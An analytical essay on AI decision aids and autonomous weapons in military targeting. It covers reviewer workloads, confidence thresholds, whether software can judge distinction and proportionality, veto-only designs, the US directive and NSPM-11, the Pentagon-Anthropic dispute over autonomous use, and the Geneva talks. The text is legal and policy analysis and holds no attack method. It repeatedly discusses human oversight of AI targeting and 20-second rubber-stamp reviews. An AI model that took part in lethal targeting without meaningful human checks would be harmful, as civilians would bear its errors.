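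Holding fire doesn't always lead to deaths either. Houston Cantwell, another retired Air Force general, told the magazine about escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010. The convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed Cantwell to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they feared for the civilians nearby and the fire didn't seem to be hitting anyone. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. The pilots had judged how much harm the delay would do, as a commander should before cutting a review short.

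Talbert proposes varying the scrutiny with the type of strike. Defence against missiles or drone swarms may leave only seconds, so some safeguards have to be dropped. Planned strikes on fixed sites allow more delay, and mistakes there can have the gravest consequences. For each target, it helps to ask whether the force could attack it just as well tomorrow. The force can usually wait to strike a warehouse, which the staff could have checked before the war, but it can't wait to strike a launcher that is about to fire.

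The workload is possible even at a high tempo. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift each for 42 people. That is about twice the size of the 20-person cell that made Maven famous, but a small fraction of the 2,000 people who did similar work in 2003. The estimate assumes that someone has already connected the sources, because a reviewer could not obtain, for example, a lease from a foreign town hall in 20 minutes.

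A larger war would strain human review. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, and thinks that tools for checking civilian harm would not apply to many of them, such as an invasion fleet or a commander in a deep bunker. He is probably right about an invasion fleet at sea. But a Pentagon official told the magazine that exploiting speed brings a much higher risk for civilians, and that jamming could send weapons off course.

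Varying the scrutiny by urgency has a weakness, because the people under pressure also decide which targets are urgent. If urgent targets get a 20-second check and others get 20 minutes, a staff that is behind on its quota will label many targets urgent to save time. Senior commanders could define the categories in advance, and auditors could compare the share of strikes labelled urgent with the share of targets that had actually moved or fired.

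### Should commanders review the system instead?

A commander can also remove civilians from the list by raising the threshold, without anyone reviewing names. At the strict threshold in the invented example, the aid lists 10,000 fighters and 980 civilians. The independent check also left 980 civilians, but it took 8,600 hours. It removed only 1,600 of the 16,000 fighters, while the strict threshold removes 6,000. The 8,600 hours therefore keep 4,400 more fighters on the list, at about two hours per fighter.

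Anyone who wants to protect civilians should look at the threshold first, because it affects thousands of people at once and someone can change it in a minute. Wolf reads the duty to verify as covering the choice of threshold too. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use an aid. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly and appoint an officer to record the aid's failures.

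A single approval before first use would not be enough. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed such a review, because the problem lay more in how the army used them. They also note that Maven began as a video analysis tool and that its operators later adapted it for targeting. A review of the original tool would not have covered the new use. Assaad and Dorsey therefore suggest repeated reviews, and the AutoPractices Project adds independent audits that don't rely on the vendor's claims, with new tests after updates.

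But reviewing only the system would go too far. Tests measure how an aid performs on average, and an aid that is right about 99 warehouses in 100 can still list the bakery. Testers in March also couldn't know that a baker would sign a lease in June. The duty to verify applies to each target, so a good average doesn't excuse ignoring a doubt about one of them. And if nobody looks at individual targets, the force will discover new kinds of error only after a mistaken strike.

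Testing the system can find errors that recur across many files, such as a bad feature or a missing database, while reviewing a single target can find errors particular to it if the reviewer has a source the system lacked. Planting known errors in the list can show how often reviewers catch mistakes, and the commander can use that rate to set the system's threshold. If reviewers catch only one planted error in 20, the commander should set the threshold as though nobody would check the list.

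## Can AI replace human assessment of who and what may be attacked?

If reviewers catch only one error in 20, a force may question whether to keep them. Some lawyers and engineers expect software to judge targets more reliably than soldiers do, and think that refusing to use it would then lead to more civilian deaths. Others reply that software can't make these judgements, or that people should make them even if it can. Most of this debate is about autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a decision aid whose proposals people approve without really checking them.

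Whether AI can replace human assessment depends largely on the part of the assessment. Software can fail because it misreads the data, because the data lack the relevant fact, or because the law requires a judgement with no agreed right answer.

| Task | Main obstacle | Would a more accurate model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Accuracy | Largely |
| Establishing its present use | Missing or outdated information | Only if someone supplies the information |
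| Inferring that a person belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities | Missing information, and interpreting what the person is doing | Partly |
| Recognising surrender or injury | Accuracy for clear signals, missing information for the rest | Largely, for clear signals |
| Resolving doubt | Unreliable confidence scores, and deciding how much doubt is acceptable | Partly |
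| Weighing civilian harm against military advantage | The nature of the judgement | Disputed |

### The comparison with real soldiers

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Arkin made the best-known case for machines. Arkin argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it isn't sure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It doesn't get angry when soldiers on its side are killed. It can carry sensors that are better than human eyes and combine information from more sources in the time available. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they expect. And a robot working alongside soldiers could record any crimes they commit.

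Arkin expected machines to outperform soldiers only in narrowly defined situations, and he thought this would happen "not soon and not easily". His prototype had run only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, complain that both camps study the machine's limits and ignore the soldier's. They report that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war. The figure presumably covers only attacks by American and allied forces, since a roadside bomb can kill civilians without anyone misidentifying them. They also point out that in the 1991 Gulf War, American fire destroyed 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that the United States lost. That share is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight, so it isn't an error rate. If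 they had destroyed 100, the same 27 mistakes would have made up 21% of the losses.

Trabucco and Heller describe an attack in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw people cutting grass with sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and they took the farmers for men because none wore a headscarf. The farmers were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all of them girls aged six to 17. Trabucco and Heller cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Software would not make the mistake for that reason, but it could learn a similar expectation if its training data showed mostly fighters in places like this one.

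In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the objections to autonomous weapons that rest on machines not being human. Heller argues that these objections assume a rational, humane soldier who doesn't exist, and thinks it "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever will.

These arguments are strongest for soldiers under fire. The people who approve a planned strike usually sit in a headquarters far from the fighting, so fear explains few of their mistakes. Panic did not cause the strike on the school in Minab, for example. But headquarters staff do get rushed, tired and overloaded with information, and software has an advantage in those conditions. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found a campaign group against autonomous weapons in 2009, adds that remotely piloted drones already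 take soldiers out of danger without handing the decision to a machine.

### Recognising an object and establishing its use

Trabucco and Heller break the principle of distinction into small tasks. Suppose an attacker sees a parked civilian lorry full of building supplies. The attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry rather than a tank, that it is civilian rather than military, and that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition. The first three tasks are mostly visual, but if the lorry is closed, no improvement in image recognition will show what is inside.

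The published accuracy figures for military image recognition are old. In 2021 a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting system had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. He said it had been trained on the wrong data. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, which means the analysts were wrong about one object in six. Military Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, but it gave no figure for analysts in the same conditions, so the gap there is unknown.

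The 60% figure is for software from 2024 or earlier, and image models have improved a great deal since, so it shouldn't be cited as a limit on what AI can do. It is still useful as a warning about deployment, because the Pentagon was already using Maven when the software was that much worse than its analysts.

The capsule endoscopy study showed that machines can find lesions that specialists miss, but military targets may be deliberately hidden. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. Another difficulty is that developers have far fewer labelled images of military objects than of cats and dogs, according to Devitt (2022), who studies responsibility in teams of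 people and AI.

Camouflage and scarce data reduce an image model's accuracy, and engineers can work on both problems. But even a perfect model that correctly identified a warehouse outside the port would miss that a bakery rents it, because the images would not show this. A human analyst with the same images would miss it too, so the example is a reason not to treat a better recognition score as a better assessment of the target, rather than a reason to keep people.

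### Who is a fighter, and who has stopped fighting?

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step. It must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and at the other's expense. Shooting at soldiers usually meets all three tests, but someone who shoots to defend his family from soldiers committing a crime fails the third, even though a drone might film the same muzzle flash in both cases.

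Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) built its case on a similar problem, arguing that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a dangerous fighter because that requires understanding what the person intends. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, replied that armed forces already attack without reading anyone's intentions, for example when a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. That reply works better for aircraft than for a man on a street. Schmitt and Thurnher also described software for recognising gestures and intentions as being in its infancy, but that description is now 13 years old.

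Reading intentions from behaviour depends partly on accuracy, and today's models can interpret a scene much better than any available in 2012. But the video may not show what the shooter was responding to. Trabucco and Heller accept that judgement is probably the hardest skill to automate. They quote the lawyer Marco Sassoli, who is optimistic about the technology but thinks it may be particularly difficult to automate the recognition of signs that someone belongs to an armed group. They reply that soldiers may be no better at this. Fighters have posed as civilians to fool human enemies for centuries.

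They are more confident about surrender. The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and software can learn to recognise a white flag or raised hands. Their confidence seems justified for such clear signals. Injury is harder to recognise, because a man lying still in a ditch may be dying or taking cover, and a soldier looking at the same image might not be able to tell either.

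An AI system also has to recognise surrender at the right moment. A decision aid at headquarters may have assessed a fighter an hour before the missile arrives, and he could have surrendered since. A satellite can't see a white flag held up inside a building. So an accurate surrender detector would do the most good on the weapon itself or on a drone watching the target, and very little in the software the commander uses to approve a list of targets.

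### How much doubt is too much?

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that programmers could have a system calculate the probability that someone is a lawful target from what it observes. A small body, which suggests a child, would lower the probability, and firing a weapon would raise it. The system would hold fire below a set threshold, which commanders could make higher in a quiet area than in the middle of a battle. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself could also wait until someone shot at it, which would remove much of the doubt.

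This requires confidence scores that people can rely on. The Air Force system of 2021 was wrong three times out of four, yet its average confidence of 90% would have passed a threshold of 80%. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with known results, and the correction holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

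Even a well-calibrated score leaves out the doubt that missing information would raise. Schmitt and Thurnher propose as a rule of thumb that the system may attack if a reasonable person with the same information would. If the system has only drone video, so does that person, and both may be confident about the warehouse. But the legal standard covers information reasonably available from all sources, as Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge elsewhere. A system that meets their rule of thumb could still attack a bakery whose lease was on file at the town hall.

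Someone also has to choose the threshold. Whether 80% or 95% is enough depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake compared with letting a fighter go, and accuracy tests can't measure that. In Schmitt and Thurnher's scheme, people choose the number in advance, so the machine applies a human judgement about doubt rather than replacing it.

### Can software weigh civilian lives against military advantage?

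Software already helps estimate how many civilians an attack will harm. Proportionality also requires someone to judge the military advantage and decide whether the harm would be excessive in relation to it. Schmitt and Thurnher think programmers could, in theory, build this judgement into a system by setting limits in advance. In intense fighting, for example, the limit might be one expected civilian death per enemy tank. It could rise if the tank belonged to a large formation or was heading for the front, and fall if the tank was driving away.

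They acknowledge that such a number would not be right everywhere. A command post whose destruction would kill five civilians is worth more to the attacker at the start of a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. For the near future, they expect people to keep making the actual decision, either when programming the system or when launching it. That decision becomes less reliable as time passes. A limit that someone set for an empty road at dawn may be unreasonable by noon, when refugees are using the road.

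Dorsey concludes that AI aids may inform a commander's judgement of proportionality but can never replace it. In her account, proportionality has no formula, because the law leaves it to a reasonable commander to judge each case in context and in good faith. People tend to let numbers displace that judgement because they give too much weight to what they can count. AI aids produce more numbers, faster, and make them look objective.

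Dorsey's evidence comes largely from wars before AI. In Vietnam, the United States scored villages by how far the South Vietnamese government controlled them, but the scores relied on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports and missed what was happening there. In 2011, the United States introduced ceilings on expected civilian deaths, above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. Dorsey argues that a commander who is allowed a certain number of deaths starts to regard that number as acceptable, even though the ceilings were never meant to define what was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

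Both sides rely on the same sentence in the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which says that proportionality leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and depends on common sense and good faith. Schmitt and Thurnher infer that a numerical limit needn't be exact, since human judgement isn't exact either, but Dorsey infers that no number can replace that judgement. The commentary, written in 1987, doesn't settle which of them is right.

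Dorsey's claim that numbers distort human judgement is stronger than her claim that software will always lack the flexibility for qualitative judgement. The history supports the first claim, and the distortion would be a reason for caution even if every number were correct. The second claim has less support. At one point she attributes the lack of flexibility to "deterministic data processing", though elsewhere she describes language models as probabilistic. She also cites studies in which language models missed subtle meanings and did worse after engineers compressed them. Those studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they didn't test the models of 2026. Compression matters for a small computer on a drone, but a headquarters can run the full model in a data centre.

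Language models also change the argument, because they don't need a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths for each tank. A model can read the operation's aims, the state of the battle and a description of the neighbourhood, and write a reasoned opinion on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The quality of that opinion is hard to test, because there are no agreed correct answers to check it against. Dorsey proposes training commanders on past cases by comparing the harm they expected with the harm that followed. Researchers could adapt this idea by giving the same cases to a model and to experienced commanders and lawyers, then asking other experts to grade the answers without knowing which ones the model wrote.

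If the experts often disagreed with one another, a high grade would show only that the model argues like a competent officer. That would still be a considerable result. It wouldn't show that the model's answer was right, but nobody can show that a commander's answer is right either.

### Cannot, not yet shown, and should not

Critics of AI targeting argue that AI can't assess targets lawfully, that nobody has shown it can, or that it shouldn't even if it could. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to critics, Heller accuses two of them, Schwarz and Renic, of moving between these positions. He says they sometimes reject any comparison between soldiers and machines, but at other times seem to say that machines will always do worse.

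Sharkey (2012), a roboticist who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, is usually cited for the view that AI can't replace human assessment of who and what may be attacked. Trabucco and Heller quote three of Sharkey's reasons: sensors could detect that something was human but not much else, the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code, and the common sense needed on a battlefield probably can't be computed.

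All three reasons are now weaker. Sensors and image models can distinguish much more than that. Machine learning doesn't need a definition in code because it learns from examples, though the people who label the examples still need one. The team that trained Lavender reportedly labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Language models now respond sensibly to many situations that no programmer described in advance. Better performance can disprove this claim one task at a time, and it largely has for recognising ordinary objects.

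The claim that nobody has yet shown that AI can replace human assessment is harder to dismiss. Trabucco and Heller concede that without further research no one can say whether soldiers or machines would do better in their own examples. They call for researchers to list the mental tasks behind each legal rule, measure how well soldiers and machines perform each task, and project how both might improve. A fair test would give people and software the same cases, time and sources, and check their answers against facts investigators had established independently.

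Such a test has to be large. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The cases must also resemble the war in which the force will use the system. If the enemy changes its vehicles and habits, the tester has to start again with new cases. A high score on a public benchmark therefore refutes the first claim but not this one.

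Whether machines or humans are better at sparing civilians also matters legally. Trabucco and Heller argue that a state with a more discriminating autonomous weapon would have to use it, because attackers must, where they can, choose the means that spare civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher use the same rule to argue that using the machine is unlawful if it would do more harm than a weapon under human control that would work as well without much more risk to its operator. Neither conclusion is much use until someone has measured the difference in harm.

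Test results can't refute the view that AI shouldn't make these decisions at all. Asaro holds that nobody may take a life without an informed human decision about that life, however good the machine is. The law of armed conflict was written for people who interpret rules and take responsibility for what they do. A commander can pass the authority to make these decisions to another responsible person, but not to a machine. If software did identify civilians better than soldiers do, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers. The ICRC likewise insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that people, not the system, have to comply with the law.

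*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's work, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on people being good. It says the law was designed around human abilities and limits, so it suits people even though both are flawed. The law may not suit a machine with quite different strengths and weaknesses.

Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, takes no position on whether machines can outperform soldiers, because the argument is meant to hold either way. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so people can choose to show more restraint than the rules demand. Shany regards this ability as central to how the law limits war. For example, the pilot Houston Cantwell held fire over an Afghan town that the rules allowed him to bomb. A force could program a machine to be stricter than the law, as Schmitt and Thurnher expect. But the force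 would have to decide in advance when to be lenient, whereas Cantwell decided after seeing the town.

Trabucco and Heller answer objections of principle by arguing that if machines killed fewer civilians, banning them would mean preferring more deaths because humans did the killing, which they think could hardly be called ethical. Schmitt and Thurnher add that people always remain involved in the decision because they program the system and choose to launch it. Asaro would not accept this, because a programmer who sets a limit is not considering the particular people the system will encounter months later.

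Better performance by software can't refute the principle that a human should decide, but it does change how many mistaken strikes result from following it. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes people would hit 21 civilian sites by mistake and software would hit 20. Insisting on a human decision then leads to one more mistaken strike. If people would hit 50, it leads to 30 more. Asaro's compromise of using the software as an adviser would prevent some of these additional mistakes, but only if people follow good advice and resist bad advice, which they don't do reliably. *Robots and Respect* reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and concludes that the case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

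The two camps are closer in practice. When software can't reliably tell fighters from civilians, Trabucco and Heller would let it attack only things that are targetable beyond question. Schmitt and Thurnher use the example of tanks in a remote desert. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Few people in this debate propose letting a machine decide alone whether the man in a particular flat is a fighter, but a decision aid whose reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name is much closer to that than to these limited uses.

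### Letting AI block an attack but not approve one

A compromise would let software stop an attack but never authorise one. A person would still have to approve every strike, so this would satisfy Asaro's principle. It would also leave people free to show mercy, which is Shany's concern. Similarly, an older idea from robotics, the "ethical governor", would prevent an autonomous weapon from doing anything the governor classed as unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher describe limits on civilian harm as "shut-down criteria", at which a system either breaks off the attack or asks a person for guidance.

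Suppose officers have approved 1,000 targets, 50 of which are civilian. Software then blocks 80% of the civilian targets and wrongly blocks 4% of the lawful ones. That removes 40 civilian targets and 38 lawful ones, and leaves 922 targets, ten of them civilian. The force loses less than 4% of its approved targets to false alarms, at least until someone rechecks them. Software that only blocks strikes doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as software that chooses targets on its own, because a false alarm usually delays a strike rather than killing someone.

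The exception is a launcher that is about to fire, where a wrong veto could lead to deaths. Commanders will therefore want to be able to overrule the software, but if anyone can overrule a veto, it is only a warning. Senior officers reportedly approved the site in Minab despite a warning about old data. It may work better to require evidence, rather than rank, to lift a veto. Someone would have to produce a recent image, or whatever else answers the objection, and in a real emergency would have to explain the decision afterwards.

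A veto works well for hospitals, schools, red cross emblems, white flags and people who appear to be children, because the software only has to detect one fact that should stop the attack. The ICRC suggests building tools that alert forces to civilians and to protected emblems, which could supply such a veto. A veto works badly for proportionality, because a system that blocks every attack expected to kill more than ten civilians will seem to permit those expected to kill nine. Dorsey describes this effect.

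Officers who know that software will veto the worst mistakes may check less carefully themselves and come to treat the absence of a veto as approval. Having them record their decisions before the software runs would help, though they would still know that it would check them. Headquarters would need to measure how many mistakes get through with and without the veto.

An enemy could also exploit a veto by painting a red cross on an arms depot. Armies have faced this war crime for as long as they have respected the emblem, but a predictable rule makes it more tempting.

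The veto also needs data sources separate from the aid's. Otherwise the officer may see both systems identify the bakery as an army depot because they rely on the same faulty data. Like any check of a finished list, the veto can't restore a launcher or a less harmful plan that the aid left out.

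## What do military policy and international talks require of human review?

The duty to verify a target applies to every attack, but the law doesn't specify how a person should check what software proposes. Armed forces have written their own policies on this, and diplomats in Geneva have debated it for more than a decade. Most of their texts deal with weapons that choose targets by themselves, and many don't cover a commander who approves a target list that software produced.

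### The American directive

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the whole Department of Defense, including the commands that fight wars, but to no other agency. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, explains that US policy requires a person to assess the setting and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, which can then operate by itself. Nobody has to be "in the loop", approving each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although some news reports have said it does. But *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN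 report by Lyngaas from May 2026, quotes a Pentagon official who cited the policy directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which would be a stricter rule than the written one.

The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. But its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify targets, point them out to an operator or rank the ones selected, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The same ranking software could therefore be covered as part of a missile battery but not on a headquarters computer. It is hard to tell whether the directive covers the Army's version of Maven, which sends the fire order to the artillery once someone approves a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would settle this by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

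Even if the directive covers an aid, the aid would probably count as semi-autonomous. It would then need testing and a legal review, but not the approval of three senior officials that many autonomous weapons need before development and again before use. The clause most relevant to omissions says that data sources should be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. An audit could reveal that the property records stop in 2021. But the relevant personnel may be engineers, and the clause doesn't require anyone to tell the officer reviewing the warehouse what the audit found.

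The directive also tries to minimise a different kind of error, "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A missile that veers into the house next door is a clear case. But if the aid leaves out the bakery's lease and the commander orders a strike on the warehouse, the missile hits the building the commander chose. The commander did not intend to bomb a bakery, but testing the missile would not have revealed the mistake.

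### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 version of the directive, and required it to review the text every year after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

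The memorandum's public text never mentions human judgement, and it mentions human oversight only to accuse rival countries of neglecting it. It defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. In targeting, people may not discover that a system needs correcting until a strike has destroyed a school. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable, but it does so in a passage about free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. Only its general requirement that AI systems operate lawfully protects civilians near a target.

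In another clause of the memorandum, the White House set the same 90-day deadline for a policy on AI in "national security systems". This clause may matter more for decision aids than the directive does, because that legal category includes software for commanding forces, whether or not it counts as a weapon. The memorandum also cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance.

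American targeting doctrine applies directly to decision aids, and the Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas the doctrine says humans initiate them today. The chapter says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, mentions a warning against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human oversight.

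Omissions would become more dangerous if people moved from initiating attacks to monitoring them. Someone who initiates an attack needs a reason for it and may notice that the reason is weak, but a monitor needs a reason to interrupt and can't get one from a fact that isn't on the screen.

ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* notes that Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy seeks faster adoption across the Pentagon. The strategy binds the department and covers decision aids, since one of its main projects is the network of AI agents that the Pentagon launched in June. It also required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not set narrower limits.

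### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude, which was part of Maven, in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough. It also objected to mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Several sources told Lyngaas that Claude still helped flag potential targets in Iran.

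On human control, the two sides were arguing about weapons that strike without a person's approval. Anthropic accepted using AI to sift intelligence for a person who then approves the strike, although an omission at that stage can mislead the person.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The concern is reasonable, because commanders need to know that a system won't be switched off in the middle of a battle. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous blind spot will also need the government's approval to fix it if the fix materially changes the system.

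### "Humans make decisions"

In spring 2026 Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Even if that is true, it may not answer the critics, since humans also approved the strike on the school in Minab. Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that investigators of the school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. Answering that requires knowing what the commander could have found out, as well as who gave the order.

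Oliverio reported that witnesses at the 16 September hearing in Congress said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The experiments on automation bias support their view. A law that only required a human signature would be easy to pass, but the 20-second checks reported from Gaza would probably satisfy it.

### Pledges and other countries' policies

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration isn't legally binding. It covers all military AI, including decision aids. Under one clause, states should train the people who use AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

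That clause goes further than most because it covers the case where a person is present but fails to check. But training is a weak remedy for omissions, since it didn't reduce the number of events that Skitka's students missed. Training in a particular aid's limitations could do more, if those limitations are known.

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers AI across the defence ministry. It requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways of achieving this. It does not specify how much understanding is appropriate for someone who has only a minute to review an output. According to Human Rights Watch, British forces tested a digital targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

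Israel's published procedure is the most specific about the reviewer, requiring an independent examination of every target the Gospel system suggests. The disputed accounts from Gaza show that outsiders can learn little about practice from such a rule when they can't inspect the reviews.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced further pledges. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI and covers much more than weapons. Support has since weakened. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. Human Rights Watch complains that the abstract language of "responsibility" in such texts can obscure duties that states already have. The criticism seems fair, because commanders already have to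 do everything feasible to verify a target, and a pledge of "appropriate" involvement adds little to that duty.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject there since 2017. The group has settled on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word used in the American directive, with "control", the word many other states and campaigners prefer. "Context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary, so a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea may need less supervision than a weapon searching for vehicles in a town.

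Under the experts' 2023 report, adopted by consensus, states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can attack, limit the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. These measures suit a weapon that operates unattended after launch. They would do little to help an officer who has to judge the evidence in a target file.

The experts' final report in 2026 set out "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Campaigners hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November would give states one year to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant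 achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

Supporters of binding rules argue that states need to act before militaries routinely use these weapons. They fear unpredictable attacks and expect that nobody will be held responsible for the attacks. Voluntary promises are also easy to undo. One president, for example, can order the American directive to be rewritten within 90 days.

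Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient, and India has maintained that a binding treaty would be premature. The United States has generally preferred non-binding commitments and has argued in Geneva that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update can remove the requirement for human approval from a weapon. Existing law does apply to these weapons, but states disagree about what it requires of their users. Settling that disagreement is one purpose of a treaty, which weakens the argument that existing law is sufficient.

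The convention works by consensus, so 163 states can't outvote the rest. Even if the experts take the full two years and recommend a binding protocol, states will still have to adopt and ratify it. The protocol would cover autonomous weapons, so it probably wouldn't apply to a commander who approves each target on a list drawn up by software.

### Where could states regulate decision aids?

The UN General Assembly has a separate process on military AI that does include decision aids. The Assembly asked states and organisations for their views in December 2024, and a later resolution led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. These talks can clarify existing law but can't bind anyone. For that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. Read literally, the moratorium would stop much of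 what Maven does, though it might still allow a tool that only warns of a school near the target. The armed forces that depend on such systems are unlikely to accept a moratorium.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares three ways states could approach AI decision aids. They could add the aids to their talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for them, or take no specific approach. The two technologies raise similar questions about reliability and human responsibility. But an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, whereas an aid's mistake causes harm only if people act on it. Autonomous weapons also operate only when a force carries out its mission, while aids shape several earlier phases.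 Blanchard and Bruun think these similarities and differences could justify any of the options, so the choice depends on what states are politically willing to do.

The first option has looked less attractive since November, because the Geneva experts have two years to finish a text on weapons and a second subject would help states that want to delay it. The second option, a new process, could concentrate on evidence and human review, but it might take another decade. The third option would leave the matter to existing law and national policy, roughly as now.

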